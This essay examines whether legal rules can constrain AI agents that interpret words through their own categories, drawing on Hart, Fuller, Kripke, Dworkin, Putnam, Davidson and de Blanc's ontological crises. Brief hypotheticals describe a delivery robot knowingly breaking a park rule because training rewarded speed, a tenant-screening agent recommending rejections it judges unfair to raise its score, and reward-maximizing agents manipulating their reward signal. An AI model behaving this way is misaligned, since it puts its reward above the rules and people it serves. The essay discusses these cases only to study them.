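# Whether legal rules can constrain an AI agent that interprets them through its own model of the world

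## How a legal text becomes an agent's action

An AI agent is a computer system that acts toward a goal with little step-by-step supervision. Some agents work entirely in software, answering email, placing orders or sorting applications, and others control machines. Law written for people already covers much of what these systems do, usually through the person or company that runs them. Some researchers want to go further and build law-following AI, meaning agents that refuse illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

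To act on a law, an agent must first interpret it. *Legal interpretation and AI* (Janeček and Sartor, 2026) defines interpretation broadly as any attempt to determine the meaning of a legal text, often in order to apply it to a particular case and act on it. People interpret laws using their shared experience of things such as parks, cars and tricycles. An AI agent uses its own model of the world, whether engineers programmed that model or the agent acquired it in training. The model may classify things differently from the way legislators did, and a rule could then constrain the agent less, even though nobody set out to break it.

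Two hypothetical agents show the difficulty. One is a delivery robot, a wheeled box about the size of a picnic cooler that carries groceries along sidewalks. Its shortest route runs through a park, where the sign at the gate reads "No vehicles in the park," so the robot has to decide whether the everyday noun "vehicle" applies to it. The other agent reads rental applications, credit reports and court records for a landlord and recommends which tenants to accept. The landlord has told it to treat applicants "fairly," a word whose meaning people dispute even when they know all the facts.

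### From the sign to the wheels

The robot needs four steps to get from the sign to a decision about its route.

First, it chooses a reading of the text. Sometimes the grammar allows more than one, as in Janeček and Sartor's example of a notice inviting applications from individuals "with a degree in law and in computing," which could mean both degrees or either one. More often the choice concerns a single word, and lawyers use interpretive canons, which are accepted guidelines for reading legal texts. Under one canon, a word has its ordinary meaning, which is what a competent speaker would take it to mean. Under another, lawyers choose the reading that serves the rule's purpose. A child's bicycle is arguably a vehicle under the ordinary-meaning canon, but probably not under the purpose canon if the rule exists to keep the park safe and peaceful. When Janeček and Sartor put the park rule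 to a chatbot, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, it answered that bicycles often count if the aim is to prevent collisions with pedestrians and are less likely to count if the aim is to limit noise and fumes. A language model can evidently produce several readings, but it has to settle on one before it can act.

Second, the agent turns the reading into a condition it can test, which logicians call a predicate. The predicate vehicle(x), for example, is true of some things and false of others. Janeček and Sartor write the park rule as "x is prohibited in the park IF x is a vehicle." An engineer can add that x is a vehicle if x is a bicycle, and continue this way down to features a machine can detect.

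The third step is to classify the facts by deciding whether the case at hand satisfies the predicate. The robot uses its information about its own motor, weight and cargo, and about where the park begins. The fourth step is to act, either by going around the park or by driving through it.

The agent relies on its own model of the world in the first three steps. It uses the model to choose a reading of the rule from the usages and purposes it knows, to state the rule's condition in terms of features the model contains, and to classify what its sensors detect. The robot also needs a model to steer, but by then it has fixed what the rule requires. Formal logic does not remove this reliance on the model. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) observed that logic yields a conclusion only after somebody has interpreted the terms, and that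 it is "silent on how to classify particulars."

The system's design determines who makes these choices. Janeček and Sartor describe two arrangements from the era of expert systems, programs of the 1970s to 1990s that applied hand-written rules. In the first, the program prompts its user to say whether the device at the gate is a vehicle, so the user does the interpreting. In the second, an engineer has already written the rule that bicycles are vehicles, and the program prompts the user only to say whether the device is a bicycle. This moves what Janeček and Sartor call interpretive power from the person on the spot to someone who has never seen the case. Critics object that an officer using her own judgment would have let a small boy through on his children's bike, and that the engineer's overbroad rule makes this harder unless the system can also grant exceptions. A delivery robot has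 no officer beside it, so either its developer has fixed the answer in advance or the robot works one out and thereby holds the interpretive power itself.

### Three different failures

Suppose a bystander sees the robot in the middle of the lawn, breaking a rule. This could have happened in three different ways.

The robot and the park's managers may disagree about what the rule means. The robot may have taken "vehicle" to cover only things that carry people. Humans can disagree in the same way. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, describes a hypothetical scooter rider who decides that the sign covers only vehicles that endanger passers-by, rides in, and gets a fine from an officer who reads it differently. The robot and the managers may also disagree about facts, for example if the robot accepts that it is a vehicle but has an outdated map that places the park's edge fifty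 meters further on. Finally, the robot may have disregarded the rule, going in because its training rewarded fast deliveries even though it understood the rule and its situation correctly.

A rough test can distinguish disagreement about meaning, disagreement about facts, and disregard for the rule. If the robot and the park keeper agree on every measurement, including weight, speed and position, but still differ over whether the rule applies, they disagree about its meaning, even though this only became apparent at the classification step. If a better map would settle the matter, they disagree about facts. If the robot agrees with the keeper that the rule forbids it to enter but drives in anyway, it is disregarding the rule. Training an agent to respect the law may reduce disregard, but it won't correct a bad map. Nor will a better map resolve a disagreement about what a word means.

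The screening agent can fail in the same ways. It may interpret fairness as identical cutoffs for everyone when the landlord wanted it to weigh each applicant's circumstances. It may attach a court record to the wrong applicant's file. Or it may identify a rejection as unfair by the landlord's standards and recommend it anyway, because its performance score counts only missed rent.

Good behavior is ambiguous as well, because a robot can comply with a rule for unrelated reasons. It might stay out of the park, as the sign requires, only because its navigation software rates gravel as impassable. Such a robot may enter once the city paves the path.

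### Hart's core and Fuller's truck

Legal philosophers have long debated how much disagreement about meaning to expect, even among humans, and the park sign comes from the best-known argument on the question. Hart devised the example to answer the legal realists, American critics who stressed how little legal rules determine. He argued that a general word must have some standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not communicate at all. An automobile is plainly a vehicle, so it belongs to this settled core. Bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes fall in the disputed fringe around it, which Hart called the penumbra. Deduction cannot decide those cases, so somebody has to take responsibility for a choice, and Hart thought that choosing well meant considering the rule's social aims.

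In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) writes that the airplane example almost certainly came from *McBoyle v. United States*, a 1931 Supreme Court case about whether an airplane was a vehicle under a federal statute on moving stolen vehicles across state lines.

Hart also described a bad way to decide such cases. A judge pictures a standard vehicle, picks out some of its features (it normally runs on land, can carry a person and can propel itself) and treats these as the test. The delivery robot runs on land and propels itself but is not built to carry anyone, so it would be allowed in under this test. Hart objected that the selection is arbitrary, because nothing in the picture of a car indicates which features matter to a rule about parks. Much the same objection seems to apply to software that learned the category "vehicle" from labeled photographs of cars and trucks.

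Lon Fuller of Harvard denied that even the core works as Hart supposed. His reply, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), describes a group of local patriots who want to mount a fully working World War II truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is doubtful that the rule excludes it. Fuller argued that easy cases are easy because any plausible purpose for the rule, whether quiet or the safety of people walking, would exclude a noisy car. Readers consider the purpose so quickly that they do not notice doing it.

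Fuller's second example is even harder for a machine. A statute imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a late train, and a man who had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fines the man with the blanket and frees the passenger has been unfaithful to the law. He plainly thought not, but a system that tested the predicate asleep(x) would fine the passenger.

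Schauer traces the disagreement to whether language alone can ever fix a core of clear cases. He also treats it as a disagreement about formality, meaning how strictly a legal system follows the letter of its rules, and notes that systems may differ on this. If he is right, an agent must know how formal the legal system it operates in is before it can interpret even a simple sign.

On Hart's account, an agent that uses words as ordinary speakers do will get the core cases right without a theory of what each rule is for. On Fuller's, it needs a view of the rule's purpose every time. It cannot simply look that purpose up, because Fuller, as Schauer explains, meant the purpose a reasonable person might see the law as serving, not what the drafters had in mind. The two accounts nearly agree about the delivery robot, because it falls in the penumbra, where Hart also wanted judges to consider a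 rule's aims. They still differ over how much discretion the decision-maker has there. Hart allowed judges nearly as much as a legislator has, which few people would knowingly give a robot, while Fuller's appeal to purpose was, at least in theory, more confining.

### Cases nobody foresaw

Bicycles were a known difficulty when Hart wrote, but a word can also fail in cases its users have never imagined, such as delivery robots. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann named this possibility open texture in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) says that a predicate has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor any fact about the world determines whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, and a metal that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a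 new kind of radiation. Hart applied the idea to law in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his later book *The Concept of Law*, where he argued that the nature of language limits the guidance general words can give.

Open texture differs from vagueness, which people can remove for practical purposes by agreeing on a cutoff. They can agree, for example, that a man is "tall" if he measures at least 1.835 meters. No such agreement removes open texture, because nobody knows in advance which cases will raise doubts. Some philosophers exempt words for natural kinds, such as "gold," because they think science will eventually discover the true boundary. Even if they are right, this helps little with "vehicle," because a vehicle is an artifact, and Shapiro and Roberts find open texture intuitively plausible for words for artifacts, such as "car" and "house."

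Shapiro and Roberts add that the trouble often begins when a presupposition fails. The meaning of "mother" was settled while the same woman always produced the ovum and carried the child, but medical technology made it possible for these to be different women. A "no vehicles" sign seems to rest on the presupposition that each vehicle comes with a driver or rider who can read the sign, and the delivery robot has neither.

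A community can repair such a gap once it appears. It can decide the new case one way or the other, let the word carry two senses, or coin a new term. American legislatures have coined "personal delivery device" and have then decided whether the device is a vehicle, though with differing scope:

- The Texas Legislature (2019) provided that a device operated in compliance with its rules is not a vehicle, but only for the purposes of one title of the state's code. A park rule with some other legal basis may still reach it.
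- The provision in the D.C. Council's *Operation of a personal delivery device* applies notwithstanding any other law, which is much broader.
- In a bill from the Wisconsin Legislature (2017), "vehicle" covers every device that can transport a person or property on a highway, apart from trains. A grocery robot fits that definition, so the bill exempts it by name, except where a statute specifically applies to it.
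- Virginia's law of 2017, according to FindLaw's *Should Sidewalk Robots Have Legal Rights as Pedestrians?*, gives a device on a sidewalk the rights and responsibilities of a pedestrian.

So the same robot may count as a vehicle in one state but not in another, and in Texas its status also depends on whether it is currently complying with the conditions. Shapiro and Roberts caution that some open texture can remain after any repair of this kind.

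### Rules and standards

A legislature that foresees trouble with a word can also decide how much to settle in advance. Lawyers call a legal norm a rule if its trigger is fixed beforehand, as with a speed limit, and a standard if its content is settled only when somebody applies it, as with "reasonable" or "fair." The park sign is a rule, although it contains an open-textured word, and the landlord's instruction is a standard. "Fair" is also a contested concept, meaning that people share the word but disagree about what fairness is.

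Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, gives the classic economic account of the choice between the two. Rules typically cost more to create, because somebody has to work out their content before any case arises. Standards tend to cost more afterwards, both for people deciding how to act and for the adjudicator who later judges what they did. Where people can determine cheaply what a rule requires, their conduct is more likely to reflect it than to reflect a standard that gets its content only after they act. Kaplow distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed that content is. A rule can be crude or elaborate, so when critics object that rules catch too much or too little, they may be objecting to crudeness.

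On this account, rules look attractive for an agent that screens thousands of applicants, because writing a rule takes work once, while applying a standard carefully takes work at every decision. "Reject anyone with an eviction case in the past five years" is easy to apply, but it also excludes tenants whose landlords sued by mistake. If the landlord only tells the agent to screen "fairly," the agent has to predict what a court or regulator would later call fair. A developer who defines fairness in the agent's code turns the standard into a rule and, like the engineer who declared bicycles to be vehicles, takes over the power to interpret it.

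### Two meanings of "ontology"

Both agents depend on a set of categories, usually called an "ontology." The word has two meanings in work on AI.

An agent's ontology is the set of kinds, properties and relations it uses to represent the world. A formal ontology is a written, machine-readable list of categories and the logical relations between them, which engineers intend several systems to share. Such a list might state that every bicycle is a vehicle and that no delivery robot is one. Systems that load the list and reason correctly can then draw the same conclusions from the same inputs. But the list does not identify the bicycles in a camera image, so the agent has to do that with its own ontology. If the agent was trained on data, nobody wrote that ontology down, and it may change as the agent learns.

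An agent's own categories can differ from the formal definitions it is given without anyone noticing. Suppose a tenant-screening agent learned from court data that used a single entry, "eviction case," for both tenants whom a court removed and tenants who won. An engineer can add a formal ontology that separates the two groups, and the landlord can then order the agent to ignore every case that the tenant won. The agent may accept the order, and even repeat the definitions correctly, but still count those cases against applicants because nothing in its records lets it tell the two groups apart.

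## Philosophical arguments about whether a different interpreter can be bound by the same rule

An agent can repeat a definition correctly and then misapply it. Two parties can agree on the wording of a rule and on every case so far, yet disagree on the next one. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether they ever had the same rule, and their answers have very different implications for whether human law can bind an AI agent.

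### Plus and quus

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein described a pupil learning to write number series. His teacher gives him the order "+2," tests him on numbers up to 1000 and finds no mistakes. Beyond 1000 the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggested that this pupil might naturally understand the order as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000. The pupil has a different idea of "the same" from his teacher's, rather than being careless or disobedient. Nothing he wrote up to 1000 could have revealed this difference.

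The philosopher Saul Kripke built a general argument on such cases in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out the argument in detail. Suppose every number a woman has added so far is below 57. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus," where x quus y is the ordinary sum of x and y if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

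Both functions give 22 for 12 and 10, and they agree on all 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, so she could do every one of those sums without giving any evidence of which function she meant. For 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. If she answers 125, she rules out this version of quus, but not one that first differs from addition when one of the numbers reaches 69. However many sums she does, some variant will still fit them all.

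Kripke's skeptic argues that if she meant plus, some fact about her must make it so, and that fact must also show that she ought to answer 125. Her past answers can't do this, because they fit both functions. Nothing else about her behavior or mind can do it either, since each candidate also allows a deviant reading or remains a mystery. The skeptic concludes that there is no fact about what she meant. He grants her a perfect memory and flawless arithmetic, because his doubt is about whether there is anything for her to remember. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, arguments of this kind apply to anything said to have content, mental or not. They would therefore cover an AI agent's internal categories as well as its words.

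The quus problem also arises for the park sign. Suppose that every vehicle the city has ever fined had a driver or a rider. Those fines fit reading "vehicle" as "machine for transport" just as well as "machine for transport with a person aboard." The delivery robot is the first case in which the two readings differ.

An engineer would naturally respond by defining the word more precisely, but the skeptic can also question the words in the definition. Kripke considered defining "plus" through counting. To add x and y, a person counts out x marbles and y marbles, puts them together, and counts them all. The skeptic replies that by "count" the person may have meant "quount," which differs from counting for large heaps. If "vehicle" is defined in terms of "transport," the skeptic can ask the same question about "transport."

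Another reply is that she means plus if she is disposed to answer any such question with the sum. But she will die before she reaches most sums, so her dispositions also fit a function that differs from addition only for sums she could never reach. This reply also cannot account for regular mistakes. If someone reliably answers 10 to "6 + 5" and 11 to "6 + 6," the dispositional view implies that she has some other function in mind, not that she is adding badly. Philosophers such as Paul Horwich and Hannah Ginsborg have defended more careful versions, but the problem of mistakes matters for law. If "vehicle" means, for the robot, whatever the robot treats as a vehicle, a robot that doesn't treat itself as one can drive into the park every night without misreading the sign.

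The same problem arises for a computer, even though its program may seem to fix every step. Wittgenstein observed that people talk as though a machine's future movements were already inside it, and forget that its parts can bend, break off or melt. A diagram can represent an ideal mechanism that never fails, while the physical machine does something else. Kripke added that a deviation counts as a breakdown only in light of what the designer intended, which brings back the original question of what a person meant.

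Kripke's skeptical argument applies equally to people and machines, so it can't show that machines are worse at following rules. The practical difference is that almost everyone answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57, whether or not anyone can refute the skeptic, while an agent that learned in another way might answer 5. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the point to language models. Training on past use may explain why a model handles cases near its training data correctly, but it doesn't justify expecting a word to keep its meaning in cases far from that data.

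*Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) argues that any rule has an unspecifiable number of interpretations, so an advanced machine may find a valid one that people do not approve of. Wittgenstein would probably have objected to calling such an interpretation valid.

### Practice and correction

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein stated the paradox that any action can be made to fit a rule, but he thought it rested on the mistaken assumption that people must always interpret a rule before following it. He proposed to use "interpretation" only for replacing one expression of a rule with another. The new expression must also be applied, so interpretations alone can never settle what to do. He concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation. People show this grasp in what they call obeying the rule and going against it in actual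 cases. A traveler follows a signpost because others trained him to react to signposts and because there is a regular custom of using them.

If this is right, the pupil who wrote 1004 made a mistake by the standard of an established practice, rather than finding a valid reading that his teacher disliked. But he may be unable to see the mistake, because he lacks the reactions the practice depends on.

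Wittgenstein also held that people who communicate must agree in their judgments as well as in their definitions. He compared this to measurement, since part of what people call "measuring" is getting reasonably constant results. Similarly, an agent and a city that share a formal ontology, with identical definitions, may still lack a common language if they classify too many cases differently.

Kripke read Wittgenstein as conceding that there is no fact about what a speaker means and asking instead when people are entitled to say that Jones means addition by "plus." They are entitled to say so when his answers agree with theirs in enough cases. If a customer hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples" and the grocer counts out five red apples, each has grounds to say that the other means five by "five." Someone who has lived alone since birth has nobody to disagree with him, so whatever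 seems right to him is right, and the notion of a correct answer does not apply.

An AI agent could pass this test even if its internal categories looked nothing like a person's, because people judge it only by comparing its classifications with their own. They stop crediting it with the concept if it goes wrong too often. The test requires agreement in "enough cases," but with human speakers a few usually suffice, since people who agree about cars and trucks almost always agree about buses. The community view does not explain why a few cases should also suffice for an agent that learned the word differently.

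Critics have attacked the community view on other grounds. Wright (1984) accepted that a community can support a thin notion of correct usage, but argued that it does no better than a lone speaker at establishing objective meaning. Simon Blackburn made a similar point about dispositions. A whole community also gives only finitely many answers, so the skeptic can say that everyone has been quadding. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker denied that Wittgenstein required a community. On their reading, a practice needs regularity over time, which a solitary Crusoe could achieve. Martin Kusch has defended Kripke at book length and considers none of the objections decisive.

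Legal rules can apply even if much of this dispute remains unresolved. Even if a lone speaker can follow a rule of his own, the rule on the park sign is part of a public practice. An agent with a private but perfectly regular practice could therefore follow its own rule correctly and still break the city's rule.

Recent papers disagree about whether AI systems take part in the kind of practice that rule-following is said to require. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that producing outputs that conform to a pattern isn't rule-following, because rule-followers belong to a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what they do. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes agents that developed their own signals through reinforcement learning (training by reward), and claims that these signals meet Wittgenstein's criteria, with the reward supplying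 the standard of correctness. Even if that claim is true, it is little help to a lawmaker, because the practice belongs to the agents. A fleet of delivery robots might share a reliable signal for "no entry" that matches no category in the city's ordinances.

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) suggests that systems that learn from examples bear out Wittgenstein's view that no rule governs the application of a rule. On this view, it seems hopeless to ask why a system calls one animal a cat and another a dog. Wittgenstein did think that reasons eventually run out, but he was describing people who had already given all the reasons they had. A rejected tenant can reasonably expect the landlord to give all the available reasons too.

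### Hildebrandt on rules that machines infer

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt uses the appeal to shared practice against machines. In her talk *The Nature of Rules Inferred by Way of ALI* (2021), she argues that artificial legal intelligence (ALI), such as software that predicts judgments from earlier ones, has no "form of life." She takes the term from Wittgenstein in *written and coded speech acts* (2021).

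Hildebrandt argues that judges must find their way through much the same physical and institutional world as the people they judge, and that their reasoning depends on tacit knowledge of that world. A computing system has only data and code to go on, even when engineers speak of its "experience." Its designers must choose proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what matters. Hildebrandt gives the example of moving from justice to fairness to equivalent error rates, each more concrete than the last. At each step the designers settle a question of interpretation, usually where the people affected cannot see it. Such a system can simulate legal judgment, but in her view it lacks the background that makes legal judgment possible.

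Slides from COHUBICOL, a project she took part in, apply this to training data. Developers who train a model on legal texts treat those texts as the truth about the law, but the texts omit the experience that went into them and how a norm developed in real life. COHUBICOL's *Where's the Edge in Data-Driven Law?* (2021) adds that machine learning assumes future cases will resemble past ones, which it calls "freezing the future, scaling the past." On this account, a system could match every judgment in its data and still fail to follow the law, because the practice that produced those judgments keeps changing. *Research Study on Text-Driven Law*, by Diver, Duarte and colleagues, argues that law needs to keep the meaning of its words stable while still letting it change.

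The premise that machines have only data is easier to accept for software that predicts judgments than for a delivery robot, which moves through the shared world and receives something like correction when a pedestrian kicks it. And human judges regularly decide cases about lives they have never led. A defender of Hildebrandt could answer that a judge who has never been evicted still knows what it is to need a home, and that a robot cannot learn this by driving on sidewalks.

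Her practical conclusion does not depend on which side of this exchange is right. She accepts that legal judgment can be made computable in several ways, but argues that the choice among them matters and that people must be able to contest it. She also argues that whoever imposes a rule should not have the final say on how it is interpreted. She thinks adding a human supervisor is not enough, because the designers have already chosen the proxies by then.

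Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, stresses that judges and AI models both extrapolate from past cases to new ones, and that the past cases may support several extrapolations equally well. He cites *McLoughlin v. O'Brian*, a 1982 English case in the House of Lords. Mrs. McLoughlin suffered nervous shock after she went to a hospital and found her family injured and one daughter dead. In earlier cases, claimants who won damages had seen the accident themselves or reached the scene very soon afterwards. Those decisions fit a rule that limited damages to people at the scene, and they also fit a rule that covered any foreseeable shock. The quus example raises the same problem, but judges have ways to choose between the rules. When precedents don't settle a case, Caputo writes, judges turn to considerations such as justice, equity, policy or principle. An AI agent would also need some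 grasp of these considerations, and people disagree about them.

### Fairness as a contested concept

The British philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that some words attract endless disputes even though their meaning is not confused. He imagined a sport in which the title of champion goes to the team that plays best rather than the team with the most points. One team relies on speed, another on accuracy, and each has supporters who insist the game should be played its way. The supporters are plainly arguing about the same title, even though they will never settle who deserves it.

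Gallie's conditions for such a concept explain why. The word must express approval of an achievement with several parts, which people can rank differently, and the achievement must be open to revision as circumstances change. Each side must know that others contest its use of the word and must be ready to defend that use against theirs. To distinguish these disputes from mere confusion, Gallie also required that all sides trace their use to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and that their competition plausibly helps to develop the exemplar's achievement. His real-world examples included democracy, art and social justice.

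An agent that screens tenants by a fixed formula for fairness would not meet these conditions. It uses the word, but it doesn't treat its formula as one of several competing accounts of fairness, and a better argument can't change its view. Even people have trouble meeting the requirement of an exemplar, because it is hard to say what the original example of fairness was. Jeremy Waldron, writing about the rule of law in 2002, suggested that the disputants may share a problem rather than an exemplar. In tenant screening, that problem would be how to choose among applicants when there are too few apartments.

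Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, drew a related distinction between a concept and a conception, which is a particular account of what the concept requires. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagined a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has examples in mind but does not mean to limit the instruction to them. If a child convinces him that something he used to do was unfair, he will say that his instruction covered it all along. He gave his children the concept of fairness, not his own conception of it. Dworkin thought constitutional phrases such as "cruel and unusual" work the same way.

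In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin argues that people can disagree without sharing a definition. If two people could use a word in the same sense only by applying the same tests for it, then two judges who applied different tests for what the law is would be like two people arguing about banks when one means riverbanks and the other means savings banks. Yet judges who disagree in this way have a real dispute. Dworkin concludes that they share a practice rather than a set of tests. Nearly everyone in the practice accepts some cases, and each judge offers an interpretation meant to show the practice in its best light. In a postscript to *The Concept of Law*, published after his death, Hart replied that he had never held the view about shared tests that Dworkin attributed to him.

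Likewise, two people can disagree about whether justice requires identical treatment or attention to need, yet agree that punishing an innocent person is unjust and that the word "justice" concerns how people should be treated. David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), proposed banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. If the landlord and the agent stop saying "fair" and speak only of "identical cutoffs" and "individual circumstances," they may find nothing left to argue about, since each can agree that the other has described a possible policy. But if they still disagree about which applicants ought to get the apartment, their dispute is not merely verbal.

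An agent can be party to such a dispute only if it has a view about that further matter and the view responds to reasons. A formula that maximizes on-time rent has no such view. A language model can produce arguments on both sides, but we would need experiments to find out whether those arguments affect its recommendations.

The father in Dworkin's example accepted that his children might one day show him to be wrong about fairness. A landlord takes the same risk if she gives a capable agent the concept of fairness without a particular conception of it, because she authorizes the agent to reject her own policy if it has a better theory. If she supplies a conception, the agent's decisions will be more predictable, but it will reproduce any mistake in that conception.

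### Poison, death and the experts

Externalists about meaning think that a speaker can mean the right thing even with a poor theory of it. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical composition. In 1750, before chemists could tell the liquids apart, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth would have associated the same ideas with "water." Putnam held that the two men would still have referred to different liquids, because each referred to whatever shared the nature of the liquid around him. He concluded that what a speaker's words refer to depends partly on things outside the speaker's mind.

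What a word refers to can also depend on other people. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could tell them apart. He called this the division of linguistic labor. Tyler Burge extended the point to beliefs in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), using the example of a patient who believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. A doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts that he was wrong. This makes sense only if his original belief was a false belief about arthritis.

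The legal philosopher Michael Moore applied this idea to the word "dead" in *A Natural Law Theory of Interpretation* (1985). People once identified death by a stopped heart, but some drowning victims whose hearts have stopped can be revived. Moore argued that "dead" refers to a real condition that doctors gradually come to understand, so a statute about the dead never applied to a person they could revive, whatever its drafters believed. In *Objectivity in Law* (1996), the legal philosopher Nicos Stavropoulos argued more generally that lawyers can share a legal concept while holding different theories of it. On his view, the correct application depends on the best account of the concept, so all the lawyers in a community could be wrong about it.

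On this view, an agent with unfamiliar categories can still mean what people mean by a word. Suppose a law bans the sale of unlabeled poison, and a shopping agent sorts chemicals by features that no toxicologist would choose. If it uses "poison" for the things people call poison, and changes its classification when toxicologists correct it, an externalist can say that it means poison but has a bad theory of it. The disagreement is then about facts, and better information can resolve it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), suggest that even a system trained only on text might refer in this way, because the words it learned from already have a history that connects them to the world.

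"Poison" suits the theory well because experts have widely accepted tests for it, and because the law's purpose of preventing harm makes those tests relevant. The fit is imperfect, though, because toxicologists can determine how much table salt would kill someone but not whether a shop must label it. Courts also sometimes reject scientific classifications, so an agent that always deferred to scientists would get some cases wrong. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the U.S. Supreme Court held that tomatoes were vegetables under a tariff law, although botanists classify them as fruit, because buyers and sellers ordinarily called them vegetables.

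"Fair" is much harder, because no experiment can settle what it refers to and experts on fairness disagree as much as anyone. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a further problem in the early 1990s, when they applied the Twin Earth thought experiment to ethics. In their example, people on Earth apply "right" to acts with good consequences, while people on Moral Twin Earth apply it to acts that respect certain duties. If "right" referred to things in the way "water" does, the two groups would be talking about different things and would not contradict each other. But most people who consider the example feel that the groups really disagree about what to do. So something other than a causal link to the world seems to give the two sides of a moral dispute a common subject.

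Moore avoids part of this difficulty because he believes there are moral facts, so "fair" can refer to one even if everybody misunderstands it. An agent could then be mistaken about fairness just as it can be mistaken about poison. But a developer cannot use the theory to determine whom the agent should consult. In practice a court may have the authority to decide, but that authority does not imply expertise about fairness.

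### Davidson on alien categories

The arguments so far set no limit on how much an agent's categories might differ from human ones. Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, doubted that unlimited difference makes sense. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) ties each conceptual scheme to a language, so two schemes differ when speakers cannot translate one language into the other.

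Davidson argued that if nobody could translate anything a creature said, there would be no grounds for thinking it was speaking. A believer in alien conceptual schemes might answer that its utterances count as language if they are mostly true, whether or not anyone can translate them. Davidson replied that nobody understands what it means for a foreign sentence to be true independently of translation, because saying when it is true requires stating the conditions in words one understands.

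Translation might instead fail only in part. An interpreter at first knows neither what a speaker believes nor what his words mean, and each is evidence for the other. She can make progress only by assuming that he is right about most things, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Suppose a friend sees a ketch sail by and calls it a "yawl," a boat that also has two masts but in slightly different positions. He may have misjudged where the masts were, or he may use "yawl" to mean what others call a ketch. If he had a clear view, the second explanation is more charitable. Davidson concluded that there is no sharp line between differences in concepts and differences in belief, and that either makes sense only when speaker and interpreter already agree about a great deal.

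Davidson's argument implies that if people can interpret the delivery robot as having beliefs about the park at all, it must agree with them about a great deal, such as where the gate is and that a stroller is something to avoid. Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that reality may contain things some minds could never conceive. He imagined people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could not translate most of what adults say about the world, even though adults would still be making claims about it. Davidson's argument also has a simpler limit when applied to machines. He described what an interpreter has to assume, but a robot can drive across the lawn even if nobody has managed to interpret it.

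His argument also permits any number of small differences. The principle of charity can make them harder to find, because an interpreter who follows it presumes agreement wherever she has no evidence against it. Suppose that a landlord checks 1,000 of the screening agent's recommendations and agrees with 990. She will assume that the agent means what she does by "eviction." The other ten applicants all won their cases in court, which suggests that the agent means something different, but ten scattered errors look much like bad data. She would find the ten only by reading the files of people the agent turned down, and she bought the agent to avoid reading those files.

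## What mathematics shows about changing models and competing definitions of fairness

The landlord's agent misread "eviction," but it kept the same categories from one file to the next. An agent that keeps learning may replace its categories after someone has written a rule in terms of the old ones. Researchers have studied this problem in small formal models, where they can write out the old categories, the new ones and the translation between them. Others have proved theorems about formal definitions of "fair," which people can disagree about even when they share the same categories and data.

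### When a goal loses its meaning

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that uses a model of its environment to predict the results of its actions, then chooses the action whose results it values most. The agent's utility function assigns each state in the model a number that represents how much the agent values that state. A programmer who understands the model can write these numbers by hand.

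When the agent finds a better model, its utility function still covers only the states of the old one. It assigns no value to any state of the new model, so the agent can't plan until it has some way to translate between the two. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its classical physics defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not contain them at all.

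A designer could avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of sensor readings, which keep the same format whatever model the agent uses. For example, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical design for a universal agent, maximizes the values it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build agents care about changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

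### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc's method applies to finite state models. Such a model has a finite number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensor reading, whose probability depends only on the new state.

He looks for a map, φ, that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The value of a new state is the average of the old states' values, weighted by those probabilities. If φ gives equal probability to an old state worth 1 and an old state worth 0, the new state is worth 0.5.

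To choose φ, de Blanc adds a map in the opposite direction and requires that each model be able to simulate the other. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the result back, the answer should be as close as possible to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold starting from the old model, and translated states should produce the right sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A computer searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

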